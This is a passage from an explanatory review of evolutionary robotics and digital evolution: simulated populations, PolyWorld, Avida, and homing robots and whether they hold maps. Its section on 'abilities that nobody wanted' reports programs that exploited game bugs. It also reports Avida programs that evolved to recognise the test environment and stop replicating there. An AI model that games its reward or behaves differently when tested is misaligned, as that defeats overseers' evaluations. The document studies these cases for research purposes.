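The paper contradicts itself about how world size affects the timing of mining. The main text says that mining "happens sooner at smaller grid sizes", but the next sentence says that populations in larger worlds discover it much more rapidly. The appendix supports the second statement with data from 128 runs in worlds 128 cells across and 64 runs in worlds 512 cells across, half of them with a compass. Populations that had not yet begun mining began at about six times the rate in the larger world. The compass multiplied this rate by about 35. Populations in the smaller world died out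 at about 25 times the rate of those in the larger one.

World size seems to have affected whether populations started mining more than how long they took to start. In the original set of runs with a compass, the populations that mined started after about 58,000 steps on average at both world sizes. Extinct populations cannot start mining, so the sixfold difference in how often mining started may partly reflect the higher extinction rate in small worlds.

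Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world simply averages out the luck of many small ones. They divided the same total area into four worlds 512 cells across, 16 worlds 256 across or 64 worlds 128 across. When agents had a compass, mining appeared in all four of the largest worlds, but in many of the smallest the population died out or never discovered it. The researchers conclude that larger worlds change how the population evolves.

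One possible reason is that a world 512 cells across has the area of 16 worlds that are 128 across, but nothing separates its parts. If each part had a 40 per cent chance of producing miners, the chance that at least one of the 16 would do so would be over 99.9 per cent, and the miners' descendants could then spread along the shore. In separate worlds, they could not reach the other 15 populations. Bejjani and colleagues give a related explanation, that a larger population tries out more mutations.

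Aaron Walsman, who led the study, emphasises that a larger population is "less likely to get wiped out by something pathological early on" (John, 2026, *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*). In worlds 256 cells across, populations that began with anywhere from 128 to 8,192 agents converged on a similar size within 50,000 steps. More initial biomass, however, let the world support more agents.

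### What sight added

In a second experiment, the whole world was water, and agents could attack one another. An attack killed every agent in a three-by-three block of cells in front of the attacker, which could then eat what they had been carrying. Some agents could see the seven-by-seven patch of cells around them, while the rest were blind but had a compass and the usual resource sensors.

Agents that could see foraged better than blind ones. In worlds 512 cells across, they spent 26 per cent of their actions moving and 53 per cent eating, while blind agents spent 42 per cent moving and 40 per cent eating. Populations of sighted agents averaged about 16,300, compared with 7,300 for blind agents, and varied less from run to run. A smaller field of view, three by three cells, helped much less.

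Bejjani and colleagues also take the attacks as a sign of specialised predation. In worlds of the same size, sighted agents attacked a third as often as blind ones and killed 0.75 agents per attack, against the blind agents' 0.38. But they acknowledge that the comparison is confounded, because blind agents sometimes formed dense clusters, in which almost any attack would kill something, and sighted agents almost never did. In the smallest worlds they tested, blind agents killed slightly more per attack than sighted ones, 0.85 compared with 0.78.

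Crowding may also explain much of the difference in the larger worlds. If the 16,300 sighted agents had been spread evenly over the 262,144 cells, a block of nine cells would have contained 0.56 agents on average, compared with 0.25 for the blind population. Sighted agents therefore killed about a third more per attack than random attacks would have, and blind agents about 50% more. These estimates are rough because neither population was spread evenly, but they suggest that sighted agents killed more per attack mainly because there were more of them to hit. The evidence that sighted agents evolved to find food by sight is much stronger than the evidence that they evolved to aim their attacks.

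How often agents attacked also depended on the rules of the world. When Bejjani and colleagues halved the damage from an attack, agents attacked much less often and spent more time moving and eating, and their populations grew.

### Taking the score away

Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, started with a fitness function and removed it, whereas the beach agents never had one. In her system, Genesis, 512 agents live on a grid of reacting chemicals. Each agent senses its own energy and the chemicals around it, then moves, releases a chemical or does nothing. At first, the fitness function scored agents on how quickly they acquired energy. Over 2,000 generations, Sharma reduced the weight of this score to zero.

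In seven of 12 runs, evolution remained active after the fitness function was removed, meaning that some genetic changes still persisted for hundreds of generations. With so few runs, the true success rate could be from about 30 to 80 per cent. These populations had already evolved under a fitness function, so the runs don't show whether evolution could have started without one.

Even in the successful runs, the complexity of the agents' behaviour always levelled off. Sharma measured it by how far a computer could compress a record of that behaviour.

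She then tested whether agents could pass this ceiling by changing their own surroundings, which biologists call niche construction. In ten runs, agents could spend energy to release a chemical around them. In ten control runs, they spent the same amount of energy but no chemical appeared. Complexity did not grow in either condition over 50,000 generations.

This result is narrow because the chemical that agents release in Genesis could serve only as a signal, whereas agents on the beach changed their surroundings by leaving behind biomass that others needed. It is also unclear whether agents in Genesis could detect the chemical, since Sharma's list of what they sense includes the grid's two chemicals but not the one they release.

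For the third change, Sharma replaced each agent's genome, a list of symbols from a fixed alphabet, with a small network that generates the agent's control rules and can gain new parts by mutation. She also grouped similar genomes into species so that new designs did not have to compete immediately with established ones. In four runs of 5,000 generations, genomes became more complex and species more numerous than in the control condition.

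Sharma calls this evidence preliminary. The new genome and the species were introduced together, so either could be responsible for the growth. The growth was also in the genomes, so it does not by itself show that behaviour had passed its earlier ceiling. A later version showed more varied behaviour as its networks grew from about 52 units to 467, and when Sharma prevented this growth, the variety stayed low. But those tests all used a single random seed.

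### Whether Genesis hides a fitness function

Sharma argues that the mechanisms regulating Genesis limit agents without favouring some behaviours over others. Three of these mechanisms are relevant to this claim.

The first rejects any offspring whose genome exceeds a cost limit. Doubling a genome's length multiplies the length-dependent part of the cost by about 2.8. Sharma calls this a hard constraint because the system has no procedure for minimising the cost. But the limit can still favour some parents over others. Suppose it allows genomes of up to 100 symbols. A parent with 100 symbols loses every offspring that gains a symbol by mutation, while a parent with 80 loses hardly any. The parent with the shorter genome therefore leaves more surviving offspring, even though the system never ranks the two.

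The second mechanism adjusts how strict the constraints are, to keep between 70 and 90 per cent of agents viable. It applies to the whole population and doesn't distinguish between agents, so here Sharma's claim is reasonable. Its formula, however, appears to have the wrong sign:

λ(t + 1) = λ(t) + 0.01 (V_target − V(t)).

Here λ is the strictness of the constraints and V is the share of agents that are viable. If the target is 0.8 and only 0.6 are viable, λ rises by 0.002, so the constraints become stricter when too few agents survive. The program may differ from the printed formula.

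The third mechanism is harder to reconcile with Sharma's claim. It keeps an archive of genomes whose behaviour is unusual, removes lines of descent that become too dominant, and puts archived genomes back into the population when novelty falls too low. Which genomes get copied therefore depends on how different they are, and this preference for novelty comes from the designer. Sharma observes that novelty search, an established method that rewards agents for being different, depends on an external archive, and Genesis has one too.

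When Sharma removed either the archive or the adjustment of strictness from Genesis, the proportion of runs that failed rose from 42 to over 90 per cent. Her results support the claim that evolution can continue without a score for any particular task, but not the claim that it did so without selection by the designer. The version with species also uses "fitness sharing", which divides an individual's fitness among similar individuals, and Sharma does not explain what fitness it divides when there is no score.

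## When survival can be had without ability

In the 1996 arena, a robot had to reach the charger to outlive its first battery charge. But selection for longer survival does not favour an ability if agents can live just as long without it. Staying parked on the charger would be an example of a degenerate survival strategy, one that needs little of the ability the experimenter hoped for. That example is hypothetical, but simulated worlds have produced real ones.

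### Easy ways to live in PolyWorld

*Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (1994) describes a simulated ecosystem that Larry Yaeger built at Apple Computer. Food grows at random places on a flat plain, sometimes divided by barriers. Each organism has a neural network whose connections change during its life. The network receives the organism's energy level, a random number and a strip of coloured pixels showing what lies ahead. Its seven outputs control eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, the width of the field of view and the brightness of the organism's face.

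Every action uses energy, and so does running the network. An organism that runs out of energy dies, and its body becomes food. Two organisms produce offspring if they overlap and both have a strong enough mating output. Yaeger used no fitness function once a population could maintain its numbers by breeding.

He built PolyWorld on the assumption that vision was so useful that evolution "could not fail to employ" it. But the first four kinds of organism he describes lived in ways that did not require sight:

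- **Frenetic joggers** ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate. Their world had no barriers and its edges wrapped around, so they ran into enough food and enough partners by chance.
- **Indolent cannibals** stayed close to their parents and offspring. They mated with their neighbours, fought them, killed them and ate them.
- **Edge runners** circled the edge of the world, where they met other runners to mate with and found the bodies of those that had died on the way.
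- **Dervishes** evolved in a world with deadly edges, like the table in Braitenberg's thought experiment. They turned rapidly, which kept them away from the edges but still brought them to food and to one another.

The cannibals were most common in early versions of PolyWorld, in which a newborn's energy was created at birth instead of coming from its parents. Its neighbours could kill it and eat it. If a newborn's body was worth 100 units, for example, and its parents spent 20 on mating and killing, they gained 80 from each offspring they ate. Yaeger then made parents supply the newborn's energy, so with the same figures they would lose 20 units each time. After the change, cannibals appeared only occasionally, near corners where organisms that steered badly tended to collect.

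Another test complicates this explanation. Yaeger removed the food that dead organisms normally left behind, and colonies of the same kind still evolved. He concluded that the organisms stayed together mainly because mates were always within reach, and less because they could eat one another. If so, it is puzzling that the new energy rule nearly eliminated the colonies. One possible reason is that under the old rule, births also took no energy from the parents. A newborn could breed before its initial energy ran out, so a colony might have kept going even if its members hardly ate. This is a guess, because Yaeger does not say which energy rule applied during the test.

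In later simulations, some organisms did use their eyes. They sped up when they saw something, and in the most recent simulation they circled pieces of food and followed one another. Others ran away from attackers or fought back. Yaeger never saw the circling or following in organisms with his older type of network, in which every unit connected to every other. He credited the newer, more flexible networks, but he was changing the program throughout this period, so other changes may have helped.

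### Why evolution often arrives at the cheap solution first

Even an algorithm that doesn't use evolution can find a way to survive without skill. In 2013, the computer scientist Tom Murphy wrote a program that played Nintendo games. It analysed a recording of a person playing to find numbers in the console's memory that tended to rise, and then searched for button presses that made those numbers rise. It played Tetris badly, and just before it would have lost, it paused the game and left it paused.

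*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2020) collects similar stories from researchers who work with evolving programs. In one, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and some programs evolved to sleep forever, which used none. In another, a team at the University of Freiburg evolved a network to play the Atari game Q\*bert for points. The network's character lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The game awarded points for the enemy's death but, because of a bug, did not count the character's death as a lost life. The network could repeat this until the game reached its limit of 100,000 frames. As in the 1996 arena, points accumulated for as long as play continued, but here play lasted longer because of a programming error.

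Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici found that unexpected solutions are so common partly because a wide range of settings can produce them. In their experiment, which Lehman and colleagues also describe, they evolved robots with two wheels and two light sensors to drive towards a light. Braitenberg had described a neat solution, in which each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. Many of the robots instead spun towards the light in loops. A very large range of connection strengths produced spinning, whereas Braitenberg's solution needed those strengths to be delicately balanced.

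This difference matters a lot at the start of a run. Suppose one random genome in 100 produces a crude strategy and one in 100,000 produces a refined one. A first generation of 100 genomes has a 63 per cent chance of containing the crude strategy and a 0.1 per cent chance of containing the refined one. By the time the refined strategy appears, it has to compete with a whole population that is already good at the crude one.

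The crude strategy can also work better than the neat one. Watson and Ficici's spinning robots were less likely to get stuck in corners, coped better with differences between individual robots, and still worked at high motor speeds, where the neat strategy failed.

Researchers can often block a shortcut by changing the environment without changing the fitness function. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve networks that learned during their lives which items were food and which were poison. They changed the items' roles every generation so that networks could not inherit the answer. Some of the best networks nevertheless had almost no connections and ignored most of what their sensors detected. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could do well by eating every second item. Shuffling the order stopped this from working, but the researchers had to know about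 the shortcut to block it, and they discovered it only by examining the networks that used it.

### An ability that stops paying

Selection can also stop maintaining an ability that has already evolved. Floreano and Keller describe experiments in which wheeled predators and prey evolved against each other. Predators scored higher for touching the prey sooner, and prey scored higher only for surviving longer before being touched. The prey could drive twice as fast as the predator, but it detected the predator only within half a centimetre, while the predator's camera could detect the prey from up to a metre away. Each robot faced the best opponent from each of the previous five generations.

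At first, most robots of both kinds turned on the spot. The prey then evolved to drive fast, and the predators evolved to track them by sight and cut them off. Some generations later, the predators had become so good at this that they lost the ability to detect and avoid walls. They almost always caught the prey before reaching a wall, so avoiding walls hardly affected their fitness.

Mutation damages abilities in every generation, and an ability lasts only if selection removes the damaged versions quickly enough. Suppose mutation destroys wall avoidance in 5 per cent of offspring, and hitting a wall halves a predator's score. If every predator meets a wall, those that can't avoid it leave half as many offspring, and their share of the population settles at about 0.05/0.5, or 10 per cent. If only one predator in 100 meets a wall, losing the ability lowers a predator's expected score by just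 0.5 per cent. Mutation then destroys the ability faster than selection removes the predators that lack it, so the ability disappears.

The prey later evolved to wait for the predator and back away as it approached. When the prey went back to driving fast along the walls, the predators evolved to back up against a wall and wait. The prey's sensors detected them too late there, because predators reflected less infrared light than the white walls. No strategy lasted, because each one changed what the other side needed to do. By contrast, the charger in the 1996 arena never moved during the main run, so an ability that helped a robot reach it kept helping.

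### When no small step helps

Some abilities would greatly increase fitness, but evolution never comes close to producing them. This happened when Floreano and Mondada put obstacles in the arena from the first generation. Biologists often picture such problems as a landscape in which each point is a possible genome and the height of the ground there is that genome's fitness. Mutation moves offspring a short distance from their parents, and selection favours those that move uphill.

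Roboticists call it the bootstrap problem when a task is so difficult that every controller in the first generation fails equally. All of the controllers are then equally likely to leave offspring, so selection cannot improve the population until one of them does better by luck.

PolyWorld was meant to run on survival alone, but it often had this difficulty because most worlds began with organisms that could not sustain a population. To get evolution started in these worlds, Yaeger used a temporary fitness function that gave credit for eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy to spare. When numbers fell too low, the program could breed new organisms from the highest scorers or create random ones. Some populations sustained themselves from the start, while others never became self-sustaining.

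Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, measured how much small steps matter. They used Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Programs earned more of it by performing logic functions on pairs of 32-digit binary numbers. The hardest function, EQU, finds the positions where two numbers have the same digit. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Performing EQU multiplied a program's processing rate by 32, and each of eight simpler functions multiplied it by 2 to 16.

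Every population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could replicate but not perform any of the functions. The researchers then varied which functions earned a reward.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

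The reward for EQU was the same in all three cases. The populations in the last row produced more distinct programs than those in the first, an average of about 21 million compared with 12 million, because their genomes tended to be shorter and their generations faster. None of the 50 populations in the last row evolved EQU, so the true success rate is probably below about 6 per cent.

In 19 of the 23 successful populations in the first row, the first program to perform EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation. That mutation worked only because the program already contained many suitable instructions. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions. No particular simpler function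 was essential, since each was skipped by some of the populations that evolved EQU.

In three of the 23 populations, EQU depended on a mutation that had been harmful when it appeared one step earlier. In the closely studied population, this mutation cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever carried it. One of them happened to produce the offspring that performed EQU. Evolution can therefore build on a harmful mutation, but only if the next useful mutation comes before selection removes the damaged program.

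Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by choosing a function that could be built from simpler rewarded ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, since complex features arise by modifying simpler ones that were already useful. This is a good answer for biology, but it means that anyone who hopes to leave an ability out of the fitness function needs surroundings that reward the intermediate stages, as the empty arena did.

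### When selection leads away from the ability

A problem can also be what researchers call deceptive, meaning that the changes that raise fitness lead away from the best solution. They often lead to a worse solution that any small change would make less fit.

Ollion, Pinville and Doncieux (2012) hypothesised in *With a little help from selection pressures* that evolving memory is deceptive because rewarding success at a task that needs memory does not necessarily reward the steps towards memory. They experimented with a robot in a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a junction with an arm on each side. In a typical T-maze task, the robot passes a signal near the start and has to remember it to choose the correct arm.

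A reactive robot that always turns left will choose the correct arm half the time. A mutant with a crude memory might choose correctly in 60 per cent of the trials in which it reaches the junction. But if its new connections also disturb its steering, so that it crashes before the junction in a fifth of all trials, it will succeed in 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent, of trials, slightly fewer than the robot with no memory. Selection will tend to discard the mutant, even if a few more mutations would have made its memory nearly perfect.

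To address this, Ollion and colleagues added a second objective that rewards a controller for having a memory, without assuming how the controller stores it. An algorithm with two objectives typically keeps a controller unless another one is at least as good on both and better on one. The mutant would then survive despite its lower success rate, because it scores higher on memory than the reactive robot. But the designer has now specified memory as an objective and left only its form and use to evolution.

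Deception makes an ability harder to evolve, but robots can still evolve something like memory in a T-maze. Blynel and Floreano (2003), in *Exploring the T-Maze*, evolved controllers for robots that had to find a reward zone and then "remember" where it was. The strengths of a robot's connections did not change during its life, so it had to hold the information in the changing activity of its recurrent network. The researchers evolved the controllers in simulation and tested them on a real robot in the simpler mazes.

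Another response to deception is to stop selecting for the goal. Kenneth Stanley had this idea while using Picbreeder, a website where people breed images by choosing which ones to mutate. While breeding from a picture of an alien face, he noticed that its eyes had moved down and looked like the wheels of a car. A few generations later he had a picture of a car, which he had not been trying to make. If he had selected for resemblance to a car from the beginning, he would probably have discarded the face.

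Stanley and Joel Lehman turned this into novelty search, an algorithm that selects the individuals whose outcomes differ most from those of the others. Suppose robots in a maze are scored by their final distance from the exit, and there is a dead end close to the exit. Robots that drive into the dead end will do well, and their descendants may stay there. Novelty search stops rewarding the dead end once robots have reached it, and robots that finish somewhere new leave more offspring, even if they finish further from the exit.

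The researcher still has to decide what counts as a difference. In this maze it might be the robot's final position, but it could also be the robot's speed or pattern of turns. Homing depended on longer-lived robots having more offspring, and novelty search removes that link. It would favour a battery-powered robot that ran out of charge in a corner where no robot had stopped before.

### Abilities that nobody wanted

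Selection for an unscored ability can work well and still spoil an experiment. Lehman and colleagues report that Charles Ofria, who had worked on the EQU experiments, wanted to study how Avida programs adapt to frequent mutations without the programs also evolving to replicate faster. He had the system pause whenever a mutation occurred, run the mutant in a separate test environment, and delete it if it replicated faster there than its parent.

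Replication rates stayed level for a time and then began to rise. Ofria noticed that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. They passed the test because they did not appear to replicate, and then replicated quickly in the main population.

No term in any formula rewarded this behaviour. The system deleted mutants that replicated quickly everywhere, and mutants that replicated slowly everywhere left fewer copies, so only those that were slow in the test and fast outside it could spread. The input numbers, like the light over the charger, were useful only as a cue that fast replication would lead to deletion.

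Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. Programs evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. This could still be an advantage because the system tested a program only when it had a new mutation, so exact copies of a program that had passed were not tested again. If the programs that passed left 1.5 times as many copies per generation as their rivals, they would make up for the deleted half within two generations, since 0.5 × 1.5² is 1.125.

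In the end, he tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed any program that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This worked because he no longer measured programs in a separate environment, where they could behave differently.

Another example comes from genetic programming, in which researchers evolve computer programs to solve problems. The programs often fill with code that does nothing, growing over the generations until they take too long to run. This useless code does not improve a program's own score, but it makes harmful changes to the program's offspring less likely. If a program has only 20 instructions and all of them work, any random change hits a working one, but if it also has 80 useless instructions, only one change in five does. Its offspring are therefore more likely to be as good as it was. In Price's equation, this advantage appears in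 the term for changes between parent and offspring, which is easy to overlook when writing a fitness function.

### How often does this happen?

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on mailing lists for stories of surprising results and published 32 anecdotes selected from 90 submissions. They conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. The range of examples makes this plausible, but the collection can't show how common surprise is, because nobody counted the experiments in which nothing surprising happened. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of how often researchers are surprised.

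Ordinary research papers tend to have the opposite bias. According to Lehman and colleagues, authors usually report their final, successful experiments as if they had run no others, and reviewers often punish those who depart from this convention. Many mishaps also have nothing to do with the question the researchers set out to answer, which is another reason to leave them out. Readers would probably overestimate how often evolution produces survival without ability if they read only the anecdotes, and underestimate it if they read only the papers.

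Yaeger acknowledges this problem in his account of PolyWorld but doesn't solve it. He describes only simulations in which a population became able to maintain itself, and doesn't say how many failed. He reports that the simpler kinds of organism appeared in several simulations, but foraging and following appeared in only one. Floreano and Keller report ten predator and prey experiments in simulation and three with real robots. Strategies changed repeatedly in both settings, but the sequence in which predators lost their ability to avoid walls comes from a single simulated run.

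Other researchers do count their failures. Pichler and Cañamero counted the runs that never got started, and Bejjani and colleagues counted extinctions. Such counts can also reveal causes. If Lenski and colleagues had described only the populations that evolved EQU, readers would have learned that the function can evolve, but not that its evolution depended on rewards for simpler functions.

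## Whether the evolved robot has a map

Floreano and Mondada recorded the activity of the homing robot's five hidden units and concluded that its behaviour relied on "a topological neural representation of the world". They argued that the robot timed its return to suit both its battery level and its position in the arena. Since none of its twelve inputs reported its position, they inferred that the network must have supplied it from an evolved map. In a later survey, Floreano made the stronger claim that this representation let the robot use its distance from home and its remaining energy to compute exactly when to head back.

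Floreano and Mondada compared a hidden unit they labelled v_h4 with cells in the brains of rats. Most cells in the rat's hippocampus are "place cells", each of which fires only when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. In neighbouring regions, "head-direction cells" fire depending on which way the rat's head is pointing. Floreano and Mondada called the similarity "only functional". A rat's location corresponds to which place cells are firing, whereas the robot's corresponded to how active a single unit was.

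Whether the robot had a map depends on what counts as one. The weakest definition requires only that some unit's activity vary systematically with position, as a light meter's reading does in a room with one lamp. A stronger definition requires the robot to keep an estimate of its position that goes beyond its present sensor readings. An even stronger one requires a model that predicts where each movement would take the robot. Floreano and Mondada argued that stimulus and reaction alone could not explain the robot's behaviour, a claim that requires the robot to have at least a remembered estimate of its position.

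### Tests with the battery and the light

To test the effect of battery charge, the researchers started the robot from four regularly spaced positions at the same distance from the charging area. The robot steered around the charging area when its battery was full, but drove straight there when the battery was at 0.12 of full charge, enough for at most six more steps.

The robot therefore used its battery reading to choose between two ways of driving. The test can't show whether it also used its distance, because all four distances were equal. They were also short, since the robot covers about 3 centimetres per step at top speed, or 18 centimetres in six steps.

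In another test, Floreano and Mondada switched off the lamps and started the robot near the centre of the arena. It still turned at the walls and drove in roughly straight lines between them, though its paths curved more than usual. For the last 18 steps, it circled in the middle. Eighteen steps use about a third of a full charge, so they inferred that the robot normally starts planning its route home when about a third of its charge is left.

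A robot could reach the charging area before its battery ran out without knowing where it was, by steering towards the light whenever its charge fell below a third. At top speed, a third of a charge is enough for about 50 centimetres, which would take it straight to the charging area from almost anywhere in the arena.

But a robot that followed this rule from a nearby position would arrive with plenty of charge left, and the evolved robot consistently arrived with about a tenth left. This is the best behavioural evidence that position mattered, but it is not conclusive. The robot's attraction to the light might have grown gradually as its battery ran down, and outweighed its avoidance of the charging area only near the end. The researchers could have checked by starting the robot with the same charge at different distances and recording when it turned back towards the charging area, but they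 do not report such a test.

In the dark, the robot did not head even roughly for the correct corner, as it could have if it had remembered its position. When the researchers moved the lamps, it searched the newly lit corner. Any map it had therefore depended on the light. The test in the dark is not decisive, though, because the lamps had been on throughout the robot's evolution, and switching them off also affected its ordinary driving.

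### Recordings from the hidden units

Floreano and Mondada recorded the activity of all five hidden units as the robot drove. Two of them, v_h0 and v_h2, were nearly always highly active except when the robot approached a wall, so they probably controlled straight driving and wall avoidance. The activity of v_h1 changed briefly after each turn. The activity of v_h4 stayed constant and low, except for two steps after each turn, until the battery reached a critical level, and then rose steadily until the robot reached the charger. The researchers thought that v_h4 was responsible for monitoring the battery and planning the last part of the route.

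These recordings show only when each unit was active. To test what v_h4 contributed, the researchers could have held it at a constant level and watched whether the robot still went home, but they do not report doing so.

When all the recurrent connections were cut, the robot could no longer even navigate properly. This shows that the connections mattered, but not that they held a map or even served as a memory. Cutting them also removes any steady input they provide. If a unit needs a total input of 2 to become active and usually gets 1.5 of it from these connections, it will be inactive without them, even if that 1.5 never varies and so carries no information.

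A less disruptive test would replace the recurrent signals with their average values while the robot drives. Floreano and Mondada made this replacement for their contour maps, but they took those measurements while the robot was stationary.

### What the contour maps measured

To make the contour maps, the researchers placed the robot at regularly spaced positions around the arena and read each hidden unit once at each position. They did this with a full and a low battery, and with the robot facing towards and away from the light.

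In the resulting maps, v_h4 had similar activity at neighbouring positions. When the robot faced away from the light, the contours formed a regular pattern oriented towards the charging area. When it faced the light, the pattern was quite different, but the charging area was still recognisable, with a gate-like shape in front of it where the robot preferred to enter. Most of the other units also had orderly but less precise maps.

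The way the researchers took these readings limits what the maps can show. The activity of the hidden units at each step is

h = f(Wx + Uh′ + b),

where x stands for the twelve present inputs, h′ for the hidden units' activity one step earlier, W and U for connection strengths, b for the thresholds, and f for the S-shaped function. Holding the recurrent signals at their averages makes Uh′ the same everywhere, so only x can make the activity differ from place to place. Within each map the battery level was constant, and the floor sensor changed only over the black patch. All the remaining variation, apart from noise, must have come from the light and proximity sensors.

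The proximity sensors detected walls only within 4 or 5 centimetres. Over about half the area the robot's centre could occupy, they detected nothing, and the light readings alone shaped the map. The map also changed with the robot's heading because the two light sensors were on opposite sides of its body.

The contour maps meet only the weakest requirement for a map. No sensor reported the robot's position, but the light readings depended on it because the lamps were in one corner. Floreano and Keller note that the light sensors could not measure distance precisely. A rough indication may still have been enough. Floreano and Mondada mention simulated agents, evolved by Treves, Miglino and Parisi in 1992, that used landmarks to find a hidden location. Those agents had similar activity patterns, although their networks were feed-forward and so had no memory.

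Another measurement is evidence against the robot remembering its position. The researchers disconnected the robot's wheels, left its recurrent connections working, and recorded the units' activity for a few seconds at each location. All the units went through cycles of activity "completely uncorrelated" with position, orientation and battery level. If the network had been storing the robot's position, the recordings would probably show some trace of it.

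Floreano and Mondada argue that v_h4 had two roles, each of which hid the other. While the robot drove, battery-monitoring signals masked the map. In the single readings, the map appeared but the battery level made little difference. This is possible, but it would mean the map was visible only when the recurrent signals were held constant, which never happened in normal driving. A defender of the map could reply that the network evolved in a moving robot and might need movement to keep track of position. Researchers could test this by predicting the robot's position from its hidden units as it drove, and checking whether the prediction was better than one based on its present sensor readings.

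### A place cell that tracked meals

A later experiment shows that such activity maps can be misleading. In *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999) evolved agents in a simulated grid arena with poison scattered throughout and food in only one corner. An agent's score was the food it ate minus the poison it ate in 150 steps. Some agents could sense their own coordinates, while others sensed only the square they were on and the three squares ahead.

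The best agents of both kinds switched between exploring in straight lines and grazing within a small area. A single unit controlled the switch. Forcing this unit to stay active made the agents explore wherever they were, and forcing it to stay silent made them graze. In both kinds of agent, the unit was mostly silent in the food zone and active elsewhere, so a plot of its activity looked like that of a place cell.

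The researchers then moved the food to the middle of the northern wall. In agents that sensed their coordinates, the unit's pattern stayed in place, and the agents scored close to zero. In agents without coordinates, the pattern moved with the food. With two food zones, it appeared in both.

In these agents, the unit tracked how recently the agent had eaten. Each meal silenced it for an average of 4.7 steps, so an agent kept grazing while it found food and soon went exploring when it found none. This memory was useful, and the agents scored higher than the best memoryless program the researchers could write, but they did not remember places.

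Aharonov-Barki and colleagues conclude that different computations can produce the same apparent place cell. In the closest equivalent test of the homing robot, the lamps were in another corner and the robot's behaviour followed the light. If v_h4 mainly reflected light, its contour map should have shifted with the lamps too, but Floreano and Mondada do not report measuring the map again.

### Managing without a map

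Rodney Brooks, whose layered robots preceded this work, argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at its surroundings again has less need to remember them, and evolved robots have often taken advantage of this. Floreano and Urzelai cite a 1994 experiment by Harvey, Husbands and Cliff in which a robot told shapes apart by comparing the activity of just two well-placed light receptors, without elaborate image processing.

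Their other example, which is closer to homing, is a robot that Lund and Miglino described in 1998. It had evolved to find a hidden location and performed about as well as rats trained under the same conditions. It used simple sequences of sensing and moving that exploited the geometry of its surroundings, without a complex representation of them. Performing as well as rats is therefore weak evidence that a robot has anything like a rat's map.

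*Power and Limits of Reactive Agents* (Nolfi, 2002) explains how agents with no internal state can do so much. A reactive agent's movements partly determine what it senses next, so it can seek out informative readings and avoid ambiguous ones, where two situations look the same to its sensors but call for different actions. It can also behave in a way that makes its readings carry extra information. For example, the homing robot's battery reading fell by a fixed amount at each step, so it also measured the time since the last recharge. A reading of 0.9 meant that the robot had left the charger about five steps earlier and could be no more than about 15 centimetres away.

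The Laboratorio di Robotica Autonoma describes a Khepera robot that evolved to find cylinders among walls, although its sensors fed straight into its motors. Its responses to individual sensor readings, together with the shapes of the objects, were enough to produce the right behaviour. It never classified an object as a cylinder or a wall before deciding whether to approach.

The homing robot was probably not purely reactive, since from some places it reached the charger only if it was already moving. Floreano and Urzelai cite this robot as evidence that evolution is not limited to reactive intelligence. But Nolfi argues that many cases lie between reactive agents and those that represent the world. For instance, an agent might keep a trace of what it has just done, which contains indirect information about its surroundings. The homing robot turned right at walls and then drove nearly straight,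 so a trace of its last turn would have contained some information about its position. The brief changes in v_h1 and v_h4 after turns fit this explanation, which requires some memory but no map of the arena.

### Must a good controller contain a model?

There is also a theoretical argument that anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that they took to show this for every good regulator. A regulator here is anything that acts on a system to keep its outcomes as predictable as possible.

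Conant and Ashby's theorem proves less than this. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates it as applying only to a regulator that has perfect knowledge of the system's state and is the simplest of the optimal regulators. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the theorem shows only that such a regulator always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby count this assignment of actions to states as a model, even though it could assign the same action to every state.

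The homing robot does not meet the premises, because its sensors detected only part of its situation, its fitness was still rising when the experiment ended, and nothing selected for the simplest network. Even if it did, the conclusion would be weak, because a rule such as "head for the light when the battery is low, and otherwise roam" would count as a model in this sense.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, offer a replacement that allows for limited sensors. An observer first decides which combined states of agent and environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set R of good states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. For each internal state x of the agent, the observer can then list the environment states that occur with x in R:

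ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

Virgo and colleagues prove that the observer can treat ψ(x) as the agent's belief about its environment. As the agent acts and senses, this belief changes consistently with the evidence, and the agent's goal is satisfied in every state the belief allows.

Suppose we count the battery as part of the homing robot and call a state good if there is charge left. We also have to ignore sensor noise, because the theorem covers only deterministic systems. If the robot always gets home in time, whenever it has six steps of charge left it must be within about 18 centimetres of the charging area. An observer can therefore say that it "believes" it is nearby. But the observer infers this belief from the robot's battery level and record of success, and could do so even if no hidden unit carried any information about position.

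Virgo and colleagues accept such cases. Under their theorem, even a doorstop, which has no internal states to change, counts as having a trivial model. A detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, is at the other extreme. Since every good regulator has a model in this sense, it is useful to ask how much the model depends on what happens inside the agent. For the homing robot, that again means finding out how much its hidden units add to its present sensor readings.

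### Agents that can pursue many goals

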